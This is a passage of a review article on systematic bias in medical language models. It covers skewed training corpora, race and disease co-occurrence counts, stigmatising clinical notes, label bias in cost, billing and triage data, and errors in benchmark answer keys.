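# Systematic bias in medical large language models: training text, tokenisation, next-token prediction and the effect of scale

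## How a medical language model is built, and what bias means here

A medical language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to write about health and answer questions about it. Clinics use these models to summarise records and draft notes, and increasingly to suggest diagnoses. The training text describes some patients and diseases far more often than others, and it contains past mistakes in care. Systematic bias is error that consistently goes in one direction. Biases in the training text may carry over into the model's medical output.

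One example of bias involves sarcoidosis, a disease in which clumps of inflamed cells form in the lungs and other organs. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a thousand times to invent a patient with the disease. The patient was a Black woman in 81% of the replies. Women and people of African ancestry do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, so an even mix would also have been wrong, but the skew was too large. A student who learned from those cases would have little reason to think of sarcoidosis in a White man with the same symptoms.

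### From a line in a chart to a working model

A medical language model learns from a corpus, the body of text that developers collect for training. A hospital chart might contain the line "34-year-old Black woman with dry cough, biopsy consistent with sarcoidosis." Confidential charts rarely reach the corpus of a general-purpose model, but published case reports and textbooks contain many similar lines. Some developers of medical models do use charts. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) describes further training on 126 million words from the emergency department of an Italian hospital, including triage assessments, nursing notes and discharge letters.

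Software then cuts the line into tokens, the units that a model reads and predicts. A common word such as "woman" is usually one token, while "sarcoidosis" may be split into several. MedGemma, an open medical model from Google, uses a fixed list of 262,000 tokens, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025).

The model is trained by next-token prediction. It receives the line up to some point, say "34-year-old Black woman with dry cough, biopsy consistent with", and assigns a probability to every token on the list. Suppose it gives 30% to the opening piece of "tuberculosis" and 2% to the opening piece of "sarcoidosis". The next word in the chart is "sarcoidosis", so the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to give that piece a slightly higher probability next time. The same thing happens at every position in the line, including the gap after "34-year-old",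 where the right answer is "Black". Training rewards only agreement with the text, and no step checks whether the pathologist read the biopsy correctly or whether this woman is typical of people with the disease.

Pretraining repeats the exercise across the whole corpus. For Olmo 3, a general model with openly published training data, this stage covered 5.93 trillion tokens, according to figures in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Some developers then repeat the exercise on medical text alone, which Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) call continued pretraining in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Their survey includes EHR-R1, a model trained this way on 3.5 million patient records.

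A model fresh from pretraining continues text, which makes it a poor assistant, so post-training teaches it to answer. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report describes the usual order as supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and the chart line might be turned into an exam question with a worked answer. Preference tuning uses comparisons between answers. For the medical model *MedXIAOHE* (2026), annotators with medical training check and rank candidate answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts graded tasks, and training makes the kinds of responses that earned high grades more likely. Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens in total, less than 1% of the number used in pretraining. Post-training therefore starts with a model that has already learned most of its associations,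 but it can also add new ones. Zack and colleagues point out that human feedback may correct some biases and introduce others.

Medical fine-tuning can enter at any of these later stages. The 27-billion-parameter text version of MedGemma received its medical training only in post-training. Google trained it on exam and consumer-health questions with answers from a larger "teacher" model, whose probabilities it learned to copy, a method called distillation. The questions included 182,806 from Indian medical entrance exams but only 1,003 from a pan-African set, plus 200,000 that the teacher generated. Anything the teacher associates with a group of patients can pass to the smaller model. The successor described in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) keeps this method and adds specialist teachers for medical images.

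Outsiders can rarely inspect such a pipeline from end to end, but they can inspect the one that Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) built in *MeditronFO*. It trains base models whose own data are public on 533,888 examples, many of them synthetic. Four clinicians rewrote the prompts that generated the synthetic questions, and their corrections show how easily a slant gets in. They removed US-centric phrasing. They also narrowed an instruction against "outdated" treatments, because it might backfire in hospitals with few resources. For questions with a known answer, the teacher model had eight attempts, and the team kept only answers that matched the key. This filter removes many invented facts, but it also rejects correct answers when the key is wrong.

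The associations in a finished model also often differ from those in its corpus, so counting words in the corpus cannot replace testing the model. ClinicalBERT is an older model that learned from hospital notes by filling in blanked-out words. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) varied the patient's race and gender in 98 sentence templates from real notes and recorded how the model's word probabilities changed. Of the statistically significant findings, 65.6% contradicted the pattern in the notes, and for Black patients the figure was 80%.

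### Three faults under one name

The word "bias" covers at least three faults in this literature, and a model can have any of them without the others.

In the sarcoidosis case, the invented patients include groups in the wrong proportions. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, which later repeated that test on newer models, measures this error as misrepresentation: a group's share among generated patients minus its share among real patients with the disease. If women make up 80% of the generated patients and 60% of the real ones, their misrepresentation is plus 20 percentage points. The generated shares should match the real ones, which are often unequal. A teacher who wants a single exam case may reasonably ask for the most typical patient, and choosing the most likely group is then not a mistake. It becomes a mistake when a thousand such cases are used to represent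 a population, for instance as training data for another model.

Unequal advice, by contrast, means that the recommendation changes even though the patients are clinically identical. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) states that a model should keep its recommendation when someone adds an irrelevant demographic detail to the case. Researchers check this with a paired-case test, which presents the same case twice and changes only the patient's identity or circumstances. Models also change some answers when the same prompt is run again. Young and Matthews (2026) stress in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that a difference between patients means little unless it exceeds this run-to-run variation.

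Bias here also includes poor knowledge of rare diseases. A model that treats every patient alike can still fail those whose illness appears in only a handful of training documents. This failure need not involve a patient's identity, but it can harm particular groups, because a disease that is common in a region with few medical publications will appear rare in the text. Ranking a common disease above a rare one is sound practice when the findings fit both, but missing the rare disease when the findings point to it is a fault.

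Reviews of the field define and categorise bias differently, which makes their totals hard to interpret. *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* (Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues, 2025) sorted 38 studies by type of harm: unfair allocation of care, stereotyped portrayal, and other gaps in performance. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) defines demographic bias as systematic variation in output by characteristics such as gender, race or age, and reports that 22 of 24 studies found it. Taken literally, that definition would count a model as biased for considering pregnancy only in women. The count also looks high, since the review's summary lists three studies with no significant or discernible bias, and Omar, Sorin and colleagues warn that negative results are published less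 often.

### When sex or ancestry should change the answer

Much of the work on fairness in language models treats any difference between groups as a failure. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) examined 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rested on this idea, so a model could do well on them by ignoring group membership. Their alternative has equal numbers of questions where the groups really differ and questions where they do not, and a model has to tell the two apart to do well.

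Lower abdominal pain calls for a different list of possible diagnoses in a woman than in a man, because the list must include ectopic pregnancy and a twisted ovary. Zack and colleagues therefore left such cases out of their paired tests. But when an X-ray has confirmed a broken ankle and the patient is in severe pain, race is no reason to choose a different painkiller.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of a disease after a finding equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the finding occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. If a disease affects 3% of patients in one group and 1% in another, a suggestive symptom with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the estimates to about 24% and 9%, and a doctor who ignored the group would misjudge both. A near-conclusive test with a ratio of 10,000 instead raises them to 99.7% and 99.0%, so the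 group barely matters. A patient's group may therefore change an estimate as far as real frequencies support, and it should count for less as the findings become more conclusive. A clinical stereotype is an association that is false or stronger than the facts support.

Race is also a different kind of evidence from sex and ancestry. Lujan and DiCarlo (2024), in *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences*, stress that racial groups are not genetically discrete and that race in medical data is a self-identified social category. A racial label in a patient's chart can give some information about ancestry, living conditions or access to care, but it is a rough substitute for asking about them directly.

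### Unequal care as training text

Pain treatment is the best-documented case of care that departs from these principles. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites an American study of emergency rooms in which 57% of Black patients with limb fractures received painkillers, against 74% of White patients, although both groups reported similar pain. In another American study it cites, 35% of minority patients with advanced cancer received the appropriate prescriptions, against 50% of other patients. The evidence on sex is less consistent. Young and Matthews cite an emergency-department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores received an opioid.

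To find out what clinicians believed, Hoffman and colleagues gave 222 White medical students and residents two mock cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone, one with a Black patient and one with a White patient. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a drug. They then judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people, 11 of them false. About half rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. Forty percent of first-year students and 25% of residents gave one of these ratings to the claim that Black people have thicker skin.

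The threshold for being counted in that half was low, since rating one false statement "possibly true" was enough, and the average trainee accepted only about 12% of the false statements. Trainees who accepted more of them rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's and were about 15 percentage points less likely to choose the right drug for the Black patient. Trainees who accepted few rated the Black patient's pain higher and chose treatment equally well for both patients. These correlations come from a questionnaire and do not establish how the same people treat real patients.

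In a follow-up, *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment and treatment*, Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) analysed the non-White trainees from the same study. These trainees held the false beliefs to a similar extent as the White trainees, but their beliefs did not predict biased ratings or treatment. The group was smaller, which weakens the test. Even so, a language model may likewise store an association that never affects its advice.

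When a clinician makes such a judgment, the chart records the resulting low pain score or mild drug as fact. A model trained on the chart has no access to the pain the clinician missed. This is a reason to expect the disparity in model output, but it needs testing. Young and Matthews ran paired pain cases on 17 models, and none of the 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant after correction for the number of tests, though their data leave more uncertainty about opioid decisions than about pain ratings.

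### The kinds of evidence

No experiment traces a sentence from the training corpus to a patient's treatment. Researchers study parts of that path separately, and some get less attention than others. None of the 38 studies that Suenghataiphorn and colleagues reviewed directly assessed bias arising after deployment.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Counts of groups and diseases in a corpus | Which patients appear beside which diseases, and how far does this depart from real frequencies? |
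| Checks of recorded diagnoses, codes and answer keys | How often is the "right answer" in the data wrong, and for whom? |
| Theory and experiments on training and tokens | Which distortions would next-token prediction or word-splitting produce by itself? |
| Generated patients | Do invented patients match the real population with the disease? |
| Paired-case tests | Does advice change with identity alone, by more than the noise floor? |
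| Knowledge tests | Does a model repeat false claims about race, and what does it know about rare diseases? |
| Work inside models | Where does an association sit, and does altering it change the answer? |
| Comparisons by size and generation | Do larger or newer models show less bias? |
| Studies of use | Do clinicians act on skewed output, and does it enter new records? |

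## Who appears beside which disease in the training text

If a model describes most patients with sarcoidosis as Black women, its training text is an obvious place to look for the reason. Co-occurrence counting measures how often each group of people is mentioned near each disease. Two large counts of open corpora both show that the text misrepresents American patients, but they differ on which group it mentions most.

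### How the counting works

A researcher lists the words that stand for each disease and each group. "Hypertension" and "high blood pressure" might both count for one disease, and "woman", "female" and "she" for one sex. A program then finds every disease word in the corpus and looks for group words within a fixed distance, called the window. In a 100-word window, the program checks 50 words on each side. A chart line about a Black woman with sarcoidosis adds one to the disease's count for Black people and one to its count for women. A line stating that a Black woman did not have sarcoidosis adds the same amounts, because the program only matches words.

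Suppose a disease appears 1,000 times, 80 of the text windows around it contain a racial term, and 36 of those terms are for Black people. The mention rate for race is then 8%, and the Black share is 45%. To judge whether that share is too high, the researcher needs to know what share of real patients with the disease are Black. The rate of the disease among Black people doesn't answer this, because a small group can have the highest rate of a disease and still make up few of the patients.

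### The RedPajama count

*Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens that imitates the training data of LLaMA-1, Meta's first Llama model. RedPajama contains web pages, books, Wikipedia articles, scientific preprints, computer code and posts from question-and-answer sites. The team took keywords from the subject headings of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and clinicians added more. The team searched for the 18 diseases for which Zack and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to invent patients, so it could compare the corpus with both GPT-4's invented patients and real American patients.

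Within the 100-word window, 8.23% of disease mentions had a racial or ethnic term nearby, and 43.27% had a gender term. Gender terms appeared near 64.0% of disease mentions in books but only 4.15% of those in computer code.

Of the racial terms, 45.70% referred to Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population. Another 37.66% referred to White people (58% of the population) and 7.89% to Hispanic people (19%). Male terms outnumbered female terms by 56% to 44%. These results held for windows from 20 to 500 words.

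Population shares are a crude comparison because some of the 18 diseases are more common in Black Americans, so Hansen and colleagues also compared the text with estimates of who has each disease. Terms for Black people were still too frequent for every disease except hepatitis B. Terms for White people were mostly too rare, especially for prostate cancer, but too frequent for tuberculosis. Women appeared too often beside HIV/AIDS and too rarely beside rheumatoid arthritis.

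The demographics of GPT-4's invented patients usually differed more from those of real patients than the RedPajama corpus did. GPT-4 overrepresented Black patients most for hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV/AIDS, lupus and sarcoidosis. For hypertension, Black patients were slightly overrepresented in the corpus but massively overrepresented in the model's output. This looks like amplification, in which a model's output is more skewed than its training text. However, OpenAI has not published GPT-4's corpus, so RedPajama can only stand in for it.

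Tuberculosis is an exception. Hispanic terms appeared too rarely near the disease in RedPajama, yet GPT-4 generated too many Hispanic patients with it. A model that only exaggerated its corpus would have generated too few. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a small part of the text, or may connect a group to a disease through something else, such as poverty. For example, a model might learn such a link from a passage about tuberculosis among migrant farm workers that contains no word on the Hispanic list.

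### The Pile and the models trained on it

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) searched a different corpus, the Pile, which holds 825 gigabytes of English text. The team, which included several of the researchers behind the RedPajama count, extended the search to 89 diseases and mainly used a window of 250 tokens. The Pile is especially useful for this work because developers trained two families of open models, Pythia and Mamba, on it alone, so researchers can count the same text that those models learned from.

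The team ranked the groups for each disease in three ways. The text ranking used the co-occurrence counts. For the model ranking, the team put every group and disease into ten sentence templates, such as "[disease] is more common in [group] patients", and averaged the model's scores. The real-world ranking used official US survey rates, which were complete enough for only 15 of the 89 diseases.

In the training text, terms for White people were the most common racial or ethnic terms beside 87 of the 89 diseases, and male terms were the most common gender terms beside 59. Indigenous people ranked second from last for 86 diseases, but in the official statistics Indigenous Americans had the highest rate for ten of the 15 diseases compared. The models' scores usually ranked Black or White people first, and ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease.

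Chen and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare two rankings. It adds one point for each pair of groups that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts one for each pair they order differently, and divides the total by the number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated ones average about 0.

The Pythia models in the study range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and the Mamba models from 130 million to 2.8 billion. At every size, the correlation between model scores and real prevalence was near zero for both race and gender. The larger models followed the corpus less closely on gender, but their scores were no closer to real prevalence. On race, the match between the corpus and the models' first-ranked group varied with size and was generally poor. These results fit poorly with the paper's claim, in its list of contributions, that model scores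 align with the corpus whatever the model's size. The scores did usually correlate better with the corpus than with real prevalence, especially on gender, but the models matched the corpus no better on diseases it mentions often than on those it mentions rarely.

The near-zero correlations need careful reading because the text ranking uses totals and the official ranking uses rates. Diabetes is an example of this problem. The expected patient shares below are approximate because they come from multiplying each group's official rate by its share of the population.

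| Group | Official rate per 10,000 people | Expected share of US patients | Share of racial terms near diabetes in the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 860 | 50% | 48% |
| Black | 1,310 | 16% | 27% |
| Hispanic | 1,320 | 25% | 9% |
| Asian | 1,140 | 7% | 11% |
| Indigenous | 2,350 | 2% | 5% |

White Americans have the lowest diabetes rate but make up about half of all patients because there are more of them. The Pile's counts match that share almost exactly. But when the groups are ranked by those counts and by the official rates, only one of the ten pairs of groups is in the same order, and tau is −0.8. The real distortion is in the other rows, where Black patients are over-represented and Hispanic patients badly under-represented. The templates have a related problem, because the average score mixes sentences like "Diabetes patients are usually White", which is roughly true, with sentences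 like "diabetes is more common in White patients", which is false.

Chen and colleagues also tested models trained on other data, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of up to 72 billion weights. No correlation with real prevalence exceeded 0.33, and the median was −0.05. All four Llama 3 models ranked Asian people first for all 89 diseases in English, and Black people first for all 89 in French. This uniformity suggests that the score partly measures how readily a model writes "Asian" or "Black" in this kind of sentence, whatever the disease. Subtracting the score for a sentence with no disease in it would help to separate that tendency from any association with the disease, but the published rankings use the plain averages.

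The gender correlations are also easy to misread. Men have the higher official rate for nine of the 15 diseases. A model that always ranks men first therefore scores (9 − 6)/15, or 0.20, without distinguishing between diseases, and one that always ranks women first scores −0.20. Many of the models have exactly these scores.

Post-training and further training on medical text changed the rankings but did not make them much more accurate. In English, the base version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights ranked Black people first for 70 of 89 diseases. The count was 86 for the chat version, which Meta tuned with human feedback, and 60 for Meditron, a version trained further on medical text. All three models' rankings correlated slightly negatively with real rates. Mistral's base model ranked Black people first for 51 diseases. One supervised fine-tune lowered that to 2, while continued pretraining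 on biomedical papers raised it to 74. The largest improvement was on gender. The Llama 2 base model ordered men and women correctly for 3 of the 15 diseases and the chat version for 10, one more than always ranking men first would have got right.

### Why the two counts disagree

White terms appear most often beside nearly every disease in the Pile, while Black terms are the most frequent overall in RedPajama. The two datasets differ less when both counts are expressed as shares. The middle column sums the published Pile counts for the 15 diseases with official statistics, which leave out Pacific Islanders.

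| Group | RedPajama, 18 diseases | The Pile, 15 diseases | US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38% | 49% | 58% |
| Black | 46% | 30% | 12% |
| Hispanic | 8% | 8% | 19% |
| Asian | 6% | 9% | 6% |
| Indigenous | 2% | 4% | 1% |

In both corpora, Black terms appear more than twice as often as the group's share of the population would predict, and Hispanic terms less than half as often. How overrepresented Black terms are varies between the counts, and in RedPajama they are so overrepresented that they are the most common, with White terms second.

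The choice of diseases probably explains part of this. The 18 diseases in the RedPajama count include sarcoidosis, lupus and hypertension, which are more common in Black Americans, while the list for the Pile covers medicine more broadly. The choice of diseases is unlikely to explain everything, since White terms outnumber Black ones in the Pile even for hypertension. Both teams tried several window sizes and got much the same order, so window size matters little.

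The keyword lists differ too. Chen and colleagues revised the earlier lists and took group terms from HolisticBias, a public collection of words that describe people. A list that counts "Caucasian" or "European" as White will find more White patients than one that does not. The corpora also contain different kinds of writing. The Pile includes a large collection of biomedical papers, which often report the race of all participants, including White ones.

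Those papers also often mention white blood cells and white matter, and neither program distinguishes colour words from racial terms. Hansen and colleagues suspect that colour words account for some of the excess of Black mentions in RedPajama. Chen and colleagues tried software that separates the two senses, but it was too slow for the whole corpus. These errors could therefore inflate the count of White terms in one corpus and of Black terms in the other. Counting both corpora with the same keyword list, and checking a sample of the matches by hand, would show how much each of these factors contributes.

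### The unmarked White patient

Terms for Black people may be over-represented in both corpora because many authors treat White patients as the default and mention race only when the patient is not White.

In *Differential Documentation of Race in the First Line*, Balderston, Gertz and colleagues (2021) read the admission notes of 1,200 patients at an American teaching hospital. The opening line of the patient's history mentioned race for 33.1% of Black patients and 16.4% of White patients. Diagnosis accounts for part of the gap, since 197 of the 200 patients with sickle cell crisis were Black. After adjustment for diagnosis and other factors, the odds that race was mentioned were still 57% higher for Black patients. Senior doctors had more than twice the odds of mentioning race that trainees did, so the practice may be fading.

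Cobert, Espejo and colleagues (2024), in *Variation in Mentions of Race and Ethnicity in Notes*, found a similar gap in 292,457 intensive-care notes from San Francisco. Clinicians recorded race or ethnicity for 20.8% of Black patients, 10.9% of Latino patients and 9.1% of White patients. The figure for Asian patients was only 4.4%, so clinicians did not record race or ethnicity more often for every non-White group.

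Teaching material has the same imbalance. Cerdeña, Jaswaney and Plaisime (2021), in *Race, Ethnicity, and Immigration Status in a Medical Licensing Educational Resource*, screened 3,537 practice questions from UWorld, a question bank that over 90% of American medical students use. Only 83 questions mentioned race or ethnicity. Black patients were mentioned at least 49 times and White patients 22 times. When race had no bearing on the answer, the patient was White 72.7% of the time. For other groups, race was often a clue to the diagnosis or a deliberate false lead. In one question, doctors give a Black man high-dose steroids for suspected sarcoidosis, but he has histoplasmosis, a fungal infection that the steroids make worse.

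Medical exam questions state a patient's sex far more often than their ethnicity. *The impact of ethnicity information in single best answer questions* cites an audit of 3,566 exam questions from three medical schools in Australia and Europe. Of the questions that described a patient, 94% gave the patient's sex, 89% the age and 7.2% the ethnicity. Counts of men and women in such text therefore come much closer to covering all the patients described, whereas counts of racial terms mostly reflect when writers thought race was worth mentioning. This selective mention can skew a model's output even if the patients are a fair sample.

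### Stigmatising language in health records

Notes also differ in how they describe patients. *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* sorts the negative language in 600 notes into five categories, including disbelief ("He claims that nicotine patches don't work for him"), disapproval and stereotyping.

The largest study, *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025), looked only at language that undermined the patient's credibility. It searched 13 million notes from one American health system for words such as "claims", "insists" and "poor historian" (a patient who gives an unreliable account). A classifier built on ClinicalBERT filtered out harmless uses, such as a patient who insists on seeing a cardiologist. Undermining language appeared in 0.82% of notes. After adjustment for insurance, diagnoses, department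 and other factors, the odds of such language were 29% higher in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients, and 15% lower in notes about Asian patients.

Hispanic patients showed no overall difference, but clinicians were less likely to question their sincerity and more likely to call them poor historians. Contrary to a familiar stereotype, terms for drug-seeking were less common in the notes of Black patients than in those of everyone else.

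Estimates of how common stigmatising or doubting language is in clinical notes depend heavily on the word list. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, found stigmatising words in 2.5% of 48,651 admission notes, while *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* reports expressions of doubt in 71.0% of 54,936 admission notes. Both studies still found more of the language they measured in notes about Black patients. Calculated from the counts in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, the unadjusted share of patients at a Chicago hospital with at least one negative description was 11.3% for Black patients and 3.9% for White patients.

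Notes about Black patients are not more negative in every respect. In *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, Black patients had higher odds of stigmatising language but also 19% higher odds of language that respected their preferences. *Exploring the Patient's Lifeworld* looked for details that present the patient as a person and found them for 69% of Black patients and 63% of White patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

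It is also unclear how much of this a language model can learn. These studies take the patient's race from a separate field in the record. A model trained on the notes alone can connect "claims" with Black patients only if the note states or hints at the patient's race, and in San Francisco the notes stated it for only about a fifth of Black patients. A model may still respond to the word "claims" itself, which paired-case tests can examine.

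### Who is missing

Patients who never enter the medical record are missing from the training text. ClinicalBERT was trained on MIMIC-III, which *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* describes as the records of over 40,000 patients at a single medical centre between 2001 and 2012. Many researchers use public datasets like this because they are available, and their work then reflects the local mix of patients and habits of writing.

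Published papers cover more places but also have gaps. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC4, a medical corpus of 89 billion tokens. The corpus contains only English documents licensed for commercial use, so it excludes studies published only in Spanish or Chinese. Nearly all of the text is research literature, and clinical guidelines make up about 0.03% of the tokens. Many of the drug trials that papers report exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses, which leaves little text about how the drugs work in those patients.

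The statistics that researchers use to check a corpus are incomplete as well. The table of official rates in *Cross-Care* lists chronic kidney disease among Indigenous Americans as 0 per 10,000, which almost certainly means missing data. The real-world ranking still places the group last for that disease, so a model that correctly associated the group with the disease would score lower.

Matching the training text to the population would not fix this. Hansen and colleagues warn that it could push small groups such as Pacific Islanders, who make up 0.19% of the US population, even further out of a model's output. A model needs more text about them than that share would provide.

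### From counts to causes

A skew that appears in both the corpus and the model may have come from the corpus, but post-training can also produce or strengthen it. If the model's skew differs from the corpus's, the corpus may still be the source, because counting how often a group and a disease appear together misses indirect associations and counts a sentence that denies a link the same as one that asserts it.

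The ClinicalBERT audit treats the disagreement between the model and the notes as evidence that the bias arises mostly inside the model. Its clearest example is the word "refused", which appears about twice as often in Black patients' notes as in White patients' notes (15.38 against 7.75 times per 10,000 words), but which the model gave a lower probability for Black women than for White men. However, the counts behind such comparisons seem very small. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of about 4.76, as if each occurrence of a word added that much, and five of the twelve words never occur in their notes. The audit also compares the model's predictions in particular sentences with word frequencies across whole notes, and these could differ even if the model were unbiased.

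Changing the corpus and retraining is a better test of cause. Maslenkova and colleagues trained nine small models from scratch, using three model designs and three corpora (HC4 and two collections of general text). They trained each model on 89 billion tokens. They then added a group label, such as "Asian patient", to exam cases about patients in pain and measured whether the probability of each painkiller rose or fell compared with the unlabelled case.

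For Black patients, models trained on HC4 leaned towards more medication, while models trained on general text tended towards less, particularly for non-opioid drugs. The models trained on general text also often prescribed opioids less when a case named any ethnic group, including White, than when it named none.

The experiment does not show that the text alone caused these differences. Models of different designs prescribed differently even when trained on the same corpus. The method of splitting words into tokens also changed with the corpus. The team trained only one model for each combination of design and corpus, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the results. All nine models are tiny by current standards, with at most 179 million weights, and Maslenkova and colleagues expect some of the effects to fade in larger ones.

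## Errors in diagnoses, codes and answer keys

Training text can describe the right mix of patients and still be wrong about which illnesses they had. A label is the recorded diagnosis, billing code, urgency score or exam answer that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. Label bias is systematic error in those labels. It can make a model unfair when they are wrong more often for one group than another.

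### How unequal records become unequal predictions

Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups have a disease. Doctors record 90% of the cases in group A but only 60% of those in group B. The disease then appears in the records of 18% of group A (0.20 × 0.90) and 12% of group B (0.20 × 0.60). A model that learns the records perfectly will predict 18% and 12%, although the true rate is 20% in both groups. Adding more records from the same doctors only reduces the statistical uncertainty around these wrong figures.

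The gap also affects individual patients. Suppose one patient from each group has symptoms that indicate an 80% chance of having the disease. If doctors miss 10% of such cases in group A and 40% in group B, the model's estimates are 72% for the patient in group A and 48% for the patient in group B. A clinic that orders a test whenever the estimate is above 50% would test only the patient in group A.

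If doctors recorded 75% of cases in both groups, the model would predict 15% for everyone, which is too low by the same amount for both groups. When recording rates differ, deleting each patient's group from the records may not remove the gap in predictions, because address, insurance or past treatment can reveal much the same information.

### Health cost as a stand-in for illness

The clearest demonstrated case of label bias in medicine involves an older prediction algorithm, not a language model. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software used a year of insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict the patient's medical costs for the following year. The health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high medical need.

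The team compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital with their later health. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Diagnoses in a record can be incomplete, but blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

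The scores predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, partly because they had less access to it. The scores therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though they predicted cost accurately.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors in the same way, changing only the label.

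| What the predictor learned to forecast | Black patients' share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Number of chronic conditions that flared up | 26.7% |

Because only the label changed, the label must have caused the difference. Doctors made the final decision about who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

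### Billing codes and triage levels

Developers can train language models to predict the codes and scores that hospitals store. Hospitals code diagnoses, largely for billing, with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases, has much more specific codes. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that over half of Orphanet's codes have no direct mapping to ICD. A doctor can therefore diagnose a rare disease correctly and name it in the notes, while the billing code records only a broader category. A model trained to predict the code would learn to leave out the specific disease, and a test based on the same codes would mark the broader answer as correct.

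The team therefore searched the notes themselves. Software found possible rare diseases in 223 of 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public set of American hospital records, and medical students confirmed 145. The team did not count how many of these cases the billing codes had missed, so it is unclear how many the codes miss in practice.

Triage levels depend more on judgement. Nurses in most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) covers 249,829 visits to seven departments for five common complaints. After a fall, the average level was 2.91 for White patients, 3.11 for Black patients and 3.14 for Hispanic patients. For chest pain, the averages were 2.55, 2.62 and 2.68. Black and White patients with shortness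 of breath had the same average.

White patients were also much older (median age 56, against 41 for Black patients), and age can justify greater urgency. When the comparison was limited to patients under 50, the gap between Black and White patients halved for falls, from 0.20 to 0.10 of a level, but only narrowed from 0.07 to 0.06 for chest pain. Among patients with chest pain, doctors did more work per visit for Black patients than for White patients, which suggests that the lower urgency did not reflect milder illness. That measure is imperfect, since patients without a regular doctor may need more tests when they arrive. Earlier research on ethnicity and triage scores had mixed results, according to *Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Severity Index Scores*.

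### Errors in exam answer keys

Developers use answer keys to score models on tests and, increasingly, to set rewards in reinforcement learning. Several teams have checked the keys of medical benchmarks, the standard question sets for comparing models.

In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), at least three American physicians re-answered each of the 1,273 test questions in MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Nananukul and Kejriwal used an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, to check 612 questions from four benchmarks, and every question it flagged was reviewed a second time. In the other two cases, the answer keys were written partly with software. *ClinicalBench* (2026) contains questions about hospital records, and one emergency physician reviewed its reference answers. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical risk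 scores from patient descriptions, and its developers used GPT-4 to extract the facts for the key. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues used AI agents to recalculate the scores, and physicians then reviewed 50 of the most disputed cases.

| Benchmark | What the check found |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 2.9% of keys probably wrong; 3.8% of questions missing information; 0.7% ambiguous |
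| Four exam-style benchmarks | 125 of 612 selected questions flagged, 25 of them as wrong or outdated |
| ClinicalBench | 29.5% of reviewed answers wrong; 19.5% in need of revision |
| MedCalc-Bench | At least 27% of 1,047 test labels probably wrong or impossible to calculate |

Nananukul and Kejriwal mostly chose to check questions that the leading models disagreed on or that every model missed, so the 125 flagged questions do not show that a fifth of all exam questions are faulty. The check also covered 60 questions that every model had answered correctly, and flagged none of them. Most of the flagged questions were ambiguous or had a second defensible answer. Removing the flagged questions raised every model's score by two or three points and barely changed the ranking.

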